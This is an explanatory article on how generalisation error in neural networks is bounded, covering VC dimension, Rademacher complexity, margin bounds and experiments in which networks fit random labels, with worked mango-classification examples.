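# Fitting random labels and path norm: how generalisation error in neural networks is bounded

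## Training error, test error and the capacity of a model class

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on cases outside its training data. Statistical learning theory studies when this happens, mainly by proving bounds on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training cases. Neural networks fit these results badly because they often have far more adjustable weights than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) sharpened the problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks to reproduce randomly drawn labels. Much of the theory now concerns bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. One measure of size is the path norm, which adds up the absolute values of the products of weights along every route through a network.

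### Training error and test error

An example from *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the basic terms. A shopper wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (from 0 for dark green to 1 for dark brown) and its softness (from 0 for rock hard to 1 for mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier is a rule that marks part of the square as good and the rest as bad. The simplest kind marks everything on one side of a straight line as good. The training sample is the set of mangoes the shopper has already tasted, each labelled good or bad.

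Suppose the shopper has tasted 20 mangoes and draws a line that puts 19 of them on the correct side. The training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, here 5%. The test error is the probability that the same classifier gets a new mango wrong. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the shopper can estimate it by tasting more mangoes. If the line misjudges 120 of the next 1,000, the estimated test error is 12%, and the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, is about 7 percentage points. Many authors call this gap the generalisation error. A small gap does not make a classifier good, because a line that is wrong half the time on both old and new mangoes has a gap of zero.

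All of this assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. A shopper who learns at one stall and then buys a different variety elsewhere has no guarantee that what they learned still applies. Sterkenburg and his co-authors call this a substantial assumption about the world, but the puzzle about neural networks arises even when it holds.

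### Functions fixed in advance and functions chosen from the data

It is easy to assess a single function that someone fixed before seeing the data. Suppose a friend hands the shopper a rule before any tasting. Each mango is then an independent trial with the same chance of an error, like the toss of a biased coin, and the observed share of errors settles near the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

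test error ≤ error on the n examples + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.039, so the true error exceeds the observed error by more than 3.9 points in at most 5% of samples. This margin does not depend on the rule, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a straight line. This is why practitioners set aside test examples that are never used in training.

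The guarantee fails when the shopper picks the rule by looking at the same mangoes. For example, a rule could mark as good only the exact points in the square where the shopper has already tasted a good mango. Its training error is 0, but it marks practically every new mango as bad, so its test error is the share of good mangoes at the stall. Luck can cause the same failure with a less contrived rule. Suppose 1,024 people each label ten mangoes by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one person does is about 63%. If the shopper adopts that person's coin tossing as the rule, its training error is 0 and its test error is 50%.

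Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, uses the idea of bad samples to describe why Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a function chosen using the sample. For every function there are some samples on which its training error is far below its test error, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps the probability of drawing one of them below δ. But the inequality does not identify these bad samples, and they can differ from function to function. A learning method that sees the sample and then picks the function with the fewest errors may well pick one for which that sample is bad, and in the worst case this happens with every sample.

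### Model classes, uniform convergence and VC dimension

The model class is the set of all functions that a learning method may return. For a method that only draws straight lines across a square, it contains every such line, and for a neural network it contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once. The samples on which this fails are the same for the whole class, so on any other sample the guarantee holds for whichever function the method picks.

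For a class with a finite number N of functions, uniform convergence takes two lines to prove, as Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* shows. Each function has a probability of at most exp(−2nε²) of a gap larger than ε, so the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most N times that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

generalisation gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

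With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 3.9 points for one function, 7.0 points for a thousand and 9.2 points for a million. The limit grows with the number of functions, but only through its logarithm. For the 1,024 coin tossers and their ten mangoes, the formula allows a gap of 70 points, and the shopper's actual gap is 50 points.

The class of straight lines has infinitely many members, so its capacity cannot be measured by counting them. Capacity is how flexibly a model class as a whole can fit arbitrary labels. The classical measure, from work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines can do this for three points that do not lie in a row, but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. For example, no line separates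 one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. A class has uniform convergence for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. In neural networks, the dimension rises with the number of weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives an upper bound of order p log p for networks with p weights whose units only switch on or off.

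A model class with low capacity may not contain a good function. If no straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones, the shopper's best line will have a training error close to its test error, but both will be high. The classical advice was therefore to choose a class large enough to contain a good function and small enough to limit the gap between training and test error.

### Rademacher complexity

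VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible data and ignores which inputs actually turn up. Rademacher complexity, for which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds, starts from the sample in hand. Keep the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and discard their labels. Draw n random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. Find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that best agreement over all draws of the signs:

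R̂(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) · ( σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ) ) ]

Here E is the average over the random signs, sup is the largest value over all functions in the class (strictly, the least upper bound), and the hat shows that the result is for this particular sample. If all outputs are +1 or −1, the expression after "sup" equals 1 for a function that matches every sign and 0 for one that matches half of them.

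The table gives an example with two inputs. For each of the four equally likely draws of signs, it shows the best agreement that each of three small classes achieves.

| Signs drawn | One function, with outputs (+1, −1) | Two constant functions, always +1 and always −1 | All four sign patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
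| Average, R̂(F) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The values in the outer columns hold for any number of inputs, as Brown University's *Rademacher Complexity* notes. A single function agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees, on average, so its complexity is 0. A class with every sign pattern on the sample always contains a perfect match, so its complexity is 1, the highest possible for outputs of ±1. The complexity of the two constant functions lies in between and shrinks roughly as 0.8/√n, to about 0.08 for 100 inputs, because a long sequence of random signs usually has nearly equal proportions of +1 and −1.

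The standard bound connects this quantity to test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + 2R̂ + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state this bound for functions with values between 0 and 1, and prove the version that uses the average of R̂ over all samples. To apply it to errors, one takes R̂ over the functions that equal 1 where a classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. For classifiers with outputs of ±1, this R̂ is exactly half of R̂(F). The last term, the confidence term, is small for large samples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it adds 1.8 percentage points, so the bound on the gap between test and training error depends almost entirely on the complexity term.

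Random signs enter the bound through its proof, which starts from the largest gap between test error and training error over all functions in the class. Replacing one example in the sample changes this largest gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is close to its average over samples with high probability. To bound that average, the proof replaces the test error with the error on a second sample of n fresh examples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping any example in one with its counterpart in the other leaves the average unchanged. A random sign for each pair determines whether to swap. Bounding the contributions of the two samples separately then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2. The factor 3 in the confidence term comes from using the complexity on the actual sample instead of its average over samples.

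A bound is vacuous when it is too weak to be informative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that a classifier's error is below some figure above 100%. With ten equally common labels, random guessing has an error of 90%, so a bound of 95% is hardly more useful. A vacuous bound is still true, and it is not evidence that the model generalises badly.

Counting functions quickly gives vacuous bounds for neural networks. If each of p weights takes one of 256 values, as in many compressed networks, the class has at most 256 to the power p members. One of the image classifiers that Zhang's team trained has about 1.65 million weights and saw 50,000 training images. With these numbers, the formula for finite classes bounds the generalisation gap at about 960 percentage points. Rademacher complexity also gives a vacuous bound if the class can fit any labels on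 the sample. The functions that record each classifier's mistakes then have a complexity of one half, and the bound includes twice this complexity, which is already 100%.

### ReLU networks and the margin

The networks in this literature are mostly ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through the function φ(t) = max(0, t), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Units come in layers, and the weights into one layer form a matrix with one row per unit. A network of depth D has D such matrices and computes

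f(x) = W_D φ( W_(D−1) φ( … φ( W₁x ) … ) ),

with φ acting on each coordinate separately. The input x has d coordinates, and the bounds later on assume that none of them exceeds B in absolute value. The last matrix has one row per label, or a single row if there are only two labels and the sign of the output decides between them. Without φ the matrices would multiply out into one, and the network could compute only linear functions. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum. Theorists often leave it out to keep the formulas short.

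A depth-2 network for the mangoes could have a first matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a second matrix (1, −2). For a mango of colour 0.8 and softness 0.3, the weighted sums are 0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5, which is positive and means "good". For a mango of colour 0.3 and softness 0.8, the output is −1, which means "bad".

The margin is the score the network gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and its size adds information that the prediction alone lacks. If a photograph gets 2.1 for cat, 0.4 for dog and −1.0 for horse, the margin is 1.7 if the animal is a cat and −1.7 if it is a dog. In a network with a single output, the output can be read as the score for "good" minus the score for "bad", so the margin is the output times the label, with +1 for good and −1 for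 bad.

Margins make it possible to apply Rademacher complexity to real-valued scores. The trouble with counting errors is that the count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, so a tiny change in a score can change it completely. The ramp loss smooths the jump. It is 1 for margins of zero or less and 0 for margins above a chosen threshold γ, and it falls in a straight line between them. It is never smaller than the error, and it changes by at most 1/γ when the margin changes by 1. A result called Talagrand's contraction lemma then limits the complexity of the loss to 1/γ times the complexity of the scores. For two labels, and for a γ fixed before seeing the data, this gives

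test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training sample + (2/γ) · R̂(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, but more training examples then count as partly wrong. The bound is therefore tightest for a classifier that gets its training examples right by a wide margin.

The width of a margin, however, depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling the second matrix of the mango network doubles every margin without changing any prediction. In the class of all networks of a given shape, the weights can be arbitrarily large, so the scores can be too, and R̂(F) is infinite. The margin bound is therefore usable only for a class that limits the size of the weights, and norm-based bounds differ mainly in how they measure that size.

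## Experiments in which networks fit random labels

The class of all networks of a given shape has too much capacity for a useful bound, but training might only produce networks from a small, simple part of that class. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 by training standard image classifiers on random labels. The networks fitted the labels with little or no error. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, the work won a best paper award at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations and ended hopes of explaining neural networks with classical bounds.

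### The randomisation test

In a randomisation test, a statistician scrambles the data to destroy a relationship and checks how the analysis behaves without it. Zhang and colleagues trained each network once on the real data and once on a copy in which every image had a label drawn at random from the classes. They drew these labels only once, so each image kept the same label in every pass through the training set. The images give no information about the random labels, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising them.

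The team used photographs from CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10 they trained reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also trained fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The team trained all of these networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. When they switched to random labels, they kept the same hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

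The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR10 in percent. Random guessing scores 10%.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
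| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With real labels, all five networks reached 100% training accuracy. The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 points with real labels and about 90 points with random ones, although its architecture, number of weights and training procedure were the same in both runs. So the functions that training reaches already form a class of high capacity. Random labels did not make training much harder. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and the total training time grew only by a small constant factor.

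On ImageNet with random labels, the full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy, which means it had memorised arbitrary labels for about 1.22 million photographs. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, where chance is 0.1%. The team had not tuned anything for this task and thought that some tuning would probably raise training accuracy to 100%.

Zhang et al. also altered the CIFAR10 images. In one variant they applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image, and in another they rearranged each image differently. In a third they replaced the images with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The small Inception network fitted the training set every time. It started to fit the noise images sooner than it started to fit photographs with random labels. One possible reason is that photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other, so they are harder to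 separate when they have different labels, whereas noise images are already far apart.

Finally, the team corrupted only some of the labels, by replacing each training label with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. At intermediate values, a network memorises the wrong labels but still learns something useful from the correct ones.

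### Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation

One explanation for good generalisation was regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each update. Data augmentation replaces training images with altered copies, such as shifted or mirrored ones. The networks in the table above used none of these techniques. If regularisation explained good generalisation, it should stop networks from memorising random labels, and networks without it should generalise badly when trained on real labels.

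With weight decay at its default strength, the small Inception network and the three-layer fully connected network still fitted all the random CIFAR10 labels, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21% of them. AlexNet failed to converge with weight decay. The small Inception network also fitted 99.93% of the random labels with random cropping and 99.28% with random mirroring and rotation. For these two runs, Zhang and colleagues changed the training schedule and ran more epochs, since augmentation greatly enlarges the set of images to memorise.

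The ImageNet results show both sides of the question. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| Regularisation of Inception V3 | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 |
| Weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 | 87.81 |
| Weight decay and dropout | – | – | 91.18 |
| Data augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 | – |
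| All three | 92.18 | 77.84 | – |

Regularisation adds 18 points of test accuracy on ImageNet. But a network that picks the right label out of 1,000 about 60% of the time without regularisation is already generalising, and the regularised networks could still memorise most of the random labels. On CIFAR10, random cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by less, from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang's team concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

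Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, qualified this by trying each technique at many strengths. With suitable settings, dropout sharply reduced how many random CIFAR10 labels a convolutional network fitted, while accuracy on held-out images with real labels stayed about the same. Weight decay and added noise were less selective. Regularisation can therefore slow memorisation considerably, even if the usual settings do not prevent it.

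### A small network that can fit any labels

The experiments show that large networks can memorise particular random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can fit every possible labelling. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates, a ReLU network of depth 2 with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen output on each of them. The network computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + w₂ max(a·x − b₂, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

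Here a is a list of d weights, and all n hidden units share the weighted sum a·x of the input's coordinates. Each unit has its own threshold b, which acts as a bias, and its own output weight w, so the network has d + 2n parameters.

The proof chooses a, b and w in three steps. It first projects the inputs onto a line, choosing a so that no two inputs have the same value of a·x. Such an a always exists, because each pair of distinct inputs rules out only the directions perpendicular to their difference. Let t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ be the projected values in increasing order. The proof then chooses thresholds so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ and so on. In this order, the first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and the last activates all of them. The output weights can then be found one at a time, with the first input determining w₁, the second determining w₂, and so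 on. This is a triangular system of equations with positive numbers on the diagonal, so it has exactly one solution.

Take three mangoes with colour and softness (0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5), labelled good, bad and good, or +1, −1 and +1. With a = (1, 1), the projected values are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the thresholds can be 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The equations are

0.2w₁ = 1

0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂ = −1

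1.0w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.2w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 5. The second becomes 3 + 0.2w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −20. The third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.2w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 40. The network has 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 weights and labels all three mangoes correctly. If the labels were bad, good and good instead, the same a and thresholds would work with output weights of −5, 20 and −30. The labels affect only this last step, solving for the output weights, so the network can fit any labels.

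For CIFAR10, where the cropped images have 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as the smallest network in the experiments. The network doesn't have to be wide, since a deeper version spreads the units over k layers and has a width proportional to n/k. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training finds weights that also fit the labels. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the weights either. If all the distances in the mango example were half as large, the output weights would have to be twice as large.

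### How learning real labels differs from learning random ones

Several findings by Arpit and colleagues suggest that networks do not learn real data by memorising it, even when they have the capacity to do so. They trained 100 fully connected networks for one epoch each, from different starting weights, and counted how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, the networks classified some examples correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time, as one would expect if they were picking up patterns that some examples fit better than others. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels gave an intermediate result, which suggests that the networks still made some use of shared patterns.

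They also measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. With real data only a minority of examples had a strong effect, but with random data nearly all of them did. Networks trained on noise also learned more complicated functions. An imperceptible change to the pixels could change the predicted label for more of the held-out images.

The clearest evidence that the networks learned the general pattern first came from training on a mix of real and random labels. When between 20% and 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it memorised the wrong labels. This fits a result by Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet, where the test accuracy of an unregularised network trained on real labels peaked at 63.16% and was 59.80% at the end of training.

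*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, October 2026) repeated the comparison on CIFAR10 with 20 convolutional networks for each kind of data, which differed only in their starting weights. Networks trained on real labels largely agreed about new images. Networks trained on the same random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. They had not learned a common rule from the random labels, such as copying the label of the most similar training image.

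The effect of dataset size on the number of epochs needed is less settled. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more epochs as the dataset grew, and that the increase was much steeper for noise than for real data, as one would expect if each arbitrary example makes fitting harder. Attri and Guth found that a wide convolutional network trained with a fixed batch size needed fewer epochs as the dataset grew. According to their fitted curves, reaching 95% training accuracy on random labels took about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000, compared with about 34 and 12 for real labels. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Both found that random labels take longer to fit than real ones, and that fitting them requires a larger network as the dataset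 grows.

Networks trained on real labels also memorise some of their training data. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on the real ImageNet labels. They also trained a single extra layer to predict a random label for each image from the classifier's internal representation. The random labels had no influence on the classifier. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of them correctly, so the representation held enough detail to identify most individual images. The same layer failed when the classifier was untrained, which rules out the extra layer as the source of the memorisation. Becker's team then penalised the classifier whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes.

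Networks also learn something useful from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 other images. The network learned the new images faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can speed up learning by itself, but most of the advantage remained when the team scaled the weights back to their original norm before continuing.

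Maennel and colleagues traced the advantage to the first layer, whose weights came to match the principal components of the images, the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. They proved a version of this for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. Random labels introduce no preferred direction in the input space, so any preferred direction in the weights must come from the inputs, and the weights end up, on average, with the same principal directions as the data. In a simple network, first-layer filters drawn at random with the learned pattern of variation recovered almost all of the advantage. The team also computed good starting weights from the images alone. With three layers set this way, a small network reached 40% test accuracy after 100 updates, compared with 31% from an ordinary start.

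The earlier training made the network learn real labels faster, but the final test accuracy was lower than without it. With a different initial scale and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed learning. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to most of the new images. This effect was weaker in wider networks.

### Random data in language models

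A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so the counterpart of random labels is text made of random tokens. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-type models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn independently from a list of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow a sequence to be encoded in fewer bits, the difference is the amount the model has memorised. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, and it rose only slightly when the team stored each weight with twice the precision.

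A random CIFAR10 label carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits for each weight of the small Inception network. If image networks can store anything close to 3.6 bits per weight, memorising the labels used only a few percent of that network's capacity.

Pretrained models can memorise random text too. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained while the original model stays fixed. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. Training all the weights of a small model gave 3.95 bits per weight, in line with the result from Morris and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with about half a billion weights, an adapter with 550,000 weights stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences.

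The order of learning that Arpit and colleagues saw in image classifiers also appears in small language models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. After 4,000 updates the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums, including those whose training answers were wrong. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 updates. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them, while also correctly answering nearly all the other training sums and new sums. Its inner layers still computed the correct result for many of the mislabelled sums before the last layer replaced it.

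Some networks, however, memorise their training examples before they learn the pattern. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared the time small language models take to learn division modulo a prime number with the time they take to memorise an equal amount of random labels. Memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. The same labels fill more of a smaller model's capacity, so smaller models memorise more slowly, and they learned the arithmetic rule before they could have memorised the examples. Many larger models memorised the examples first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

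## Does fitting random labels imply poor generalisation?

Discussions of the random-label experiments often run together three claims about generalisation:

- A network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new images. This is true by construction.
- An architecture that can fit random labels generalises badly on real ones. This is false.
- Of two networks that fit the same real examples, the one that has also memorised random labels does worse on new images. This is usually true, but the difference can be very small.

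### Why random training labels give chance accuracy

If the test images are also labelled at random from ten classes, any prediction has a one in ten chance of matching the label, so the expected accuracy is 10% for a neural network, a lookup table or a human expert. The expected accuracy is still 10% with the real test labels, provided that the training procedure treats the ten class names alike, because the training set gives no clue about which name goes with which kind of image. Attri and Guth checked this by training networks on random labels from different starting weights, and found that the predictions for unseen images spread evenly over the classes.

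Any method that fits random labels in ten classes has a generalisation gap of about 90 points on those labels. This gap does not indicate how well the same method will do on real labels.

### The argument from capacity

The claim that such architectures generalise badly on real labels rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Networks of this architecture can fit random labels on the training images.
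2. Their Rademacher complexity on those images is therefore close to 1, the highest possible value.
3. The standard bound on test error is therefore vacuous.
4. A method without a useful bound will probably overfit.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound. The experiments used ten classes and a single draw of labels, whereas Rademacher complexity uses two signs and averages over all draws. Neither difference matters much. Merging the ten classes into two groups of five turns random ten-way labels into random signs. Changing one sign changes the best agreement between the network and the signs by at most 2/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality a single draw on 50,000 images exceeds the average by more than 0.011 in at most 5% of cases. If training misses the best-fitting function, the experiment underestimates the complexity. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the complexity at about 1.

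Step 4 does not follow. A uniform convergence guarantee must cover every possible data distribution. When a class is too rich to have one, the gap is large on some distribution, such as CIFAR10 images with random labels, but it may still be small on the same images with their real labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a complex class can work well on a limited range of distributions that happen to suit it, and that the expectation of failure is a statistical intuition rather than a theorem. The intuition is strong. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, quotes a popular textbook's view that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

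Some very simple methods can fit random labels and still generalise well when the labels are real. A shopper could give each new mango the label of the most similar mango tasted so far. This nearest-neighbour rule fits any labels, so the class of functions it can return has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, and with random labels its test error is 50%. Yet for large samples, as Belkin recalls, a classical result limits its test error to twice that of the best possible rule. If the best rule mislabels 5% of mangoes, the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels at most 10%. The proof doesn't use uniform convergence.

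Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, built an even smaller example, in which a linear model learns from four examples and predicts a fifth. Each example has six features and a label of +1 or −1. In the "real" dataset, each example's label appears in two features, one unique to that example and the sixth, which all the examples share. In the "random" dataset, the sixth feature is always zero. Gradient descent from zero weights fits both training sets exactly. On the random data, it gives each of the four training examples' individual features a weight of 1 and predicts 0 for the fifth example, whose label is −1. On the real data, all four examples raise the weight of the shared feature, so it grows four times as fast as the others. It ends at 0.8, against 0.2 for each individual feature, and the model predicts −0.8 for the fifth example. The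 weights learned from the random data would also fit the real training examples exactly, but gradient descent does not reach them on the real data. The model class and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the difference in the generalisation gap comes from the data.

Zhang and colleagues' results with real labels contradict the claim that fitting random labels implies poor generalisation. All five of their CIFAR10 networks fitted at least 99% of the random labels, but their test accuracy with real labels ranged from about 50% to 86%, so the ability to fit random labels did not distinguish the better networks from the worse ones.

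The speed of fitting random labels is no better a guide to generalisation, at least for kernel machines. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum over all training examples, in which examples closer to the new input count for more. With a Gaussian kernel, an example's influence falls off smoothly with distance, while with a Laplacian kernel it has a sharp peak at the example itself. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) counted the passes through the training data that each kernel needed to reach zero training error on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and recorded speech sounds (TIMIT).

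| Kernel and labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, real labels | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian, random labels | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, real labels | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random labels | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

Laplacian kernel machines fitted random labels almost as easily as ReLU networks do, while Gaussian kernel machines had great difficulty. The two kinds performed about equally well on new data with real labels.

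### Effective capacity

A defender of the classical explanation can reply that the relevant capacity is that of the part of the class that training can reach, not that of the whole architecture. This effective capacity may be low.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label result rules out a low effective capacity. If the capacity were low, training error would be close to test error for any labels. Random labels raise the test error to 90%, so the training error would also have to be near 90%, but Zhang and colleagues found a training error of zero.

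The same reasoning rules out every measure that ignores the labels. Suppose a theorem limits the gap to some number c, which depends only on the architecture, the images and the training procedure. To hold for the run with random labels, c must be at least 90 points. It has the same value for the run with real labels, where the small Inception network's actual gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues applied this argument to uniform stability, which is the most the loss can change, over all datasets, when one training example is replaced. Because it is a maximum over all datasets, it does not depend on the labels either.

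A measure computed from the trained network escapes this argument, because the two runs end with different weights. One example is a bound for countable classes, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) includes among the decades-old tools that can describe the behaviour of neural networks. Before seeing the data, one gives each function f in the class a weight P(f), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

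test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With N functions of equal weight, this is the earlier formula for finite classes. With unequal weights, some functions get a tighter limit than others. A natural choice is to halve the weight for each additional bit needed to describe the function in some fixed code, so that a function with a b-bit description has ln(1/P(f)) = 0.69b. The 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them needs, on average, a description at least that long. The limit on its gap is then about 107 points, which is vacuous, as it should be. If a network that fitted the real labels could be described in 10,000 bits, its limit would be about 26 points.

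The bound holds for any code chosen beforehand, but it is useful only if the networks that fit real data have short descriptions in that code. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as an assumption about the data that the theorem does not establish.

Trained networks differ measurably depending on their labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared real and random labels in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network for sequences). The inner weight matrices had low rank (few independent directions) with real labels and much higher rank with random labels. Consecutive layers also became aligned under real labels, while under random labels this alignment appeared and then vanished during training. A measure that distinguishes the two cases is still only a candidate for bounding the generalisation gap until a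 theorem connects it to the gap.

### Memorising wrong labels without much harm

There is good evidence that memorising random labels makes a network generalise worse. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the CIFAR10 labels, test error rose steadily. Researchers have also added randomly labelled images to a correctly labelled training set to produce networks that fit the same real images but generalise differently. Becker and colleagues put wrong labels into ImageNet and found that their penalty on memorisation then raised test accuracy substantially.

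When the labels were correct, the same penalty did not improve test accuracy on small subsets of ImageNet, although networks memorised more of those subsets. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, networks trained with the penalty could no longer recognise the rare classes. Becker's team suggests that the few training examples of a rare kind of image are the best guide to new ones, and that a network that cannot memorise them relies on accidental patterns instead.

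Fitting wrong labels sometimes harms generalisation very little. If coin tosses replace 80% of the labels in a two-class problem, in both training and test data, about 40% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that always predicted the true class would then have a test error of about 40%, and guessing would give 50%. In experiments by Belkin and colleagues, kernel machines that fitted every corrupted training label stayed close to the best possible error at this level of noise. In another test, only one of 50 input coordinates carried information about the class. Corrupting 1% of the labels made the norm of the solution more than ten times larger, but the test error was 1%, the lowest possible.

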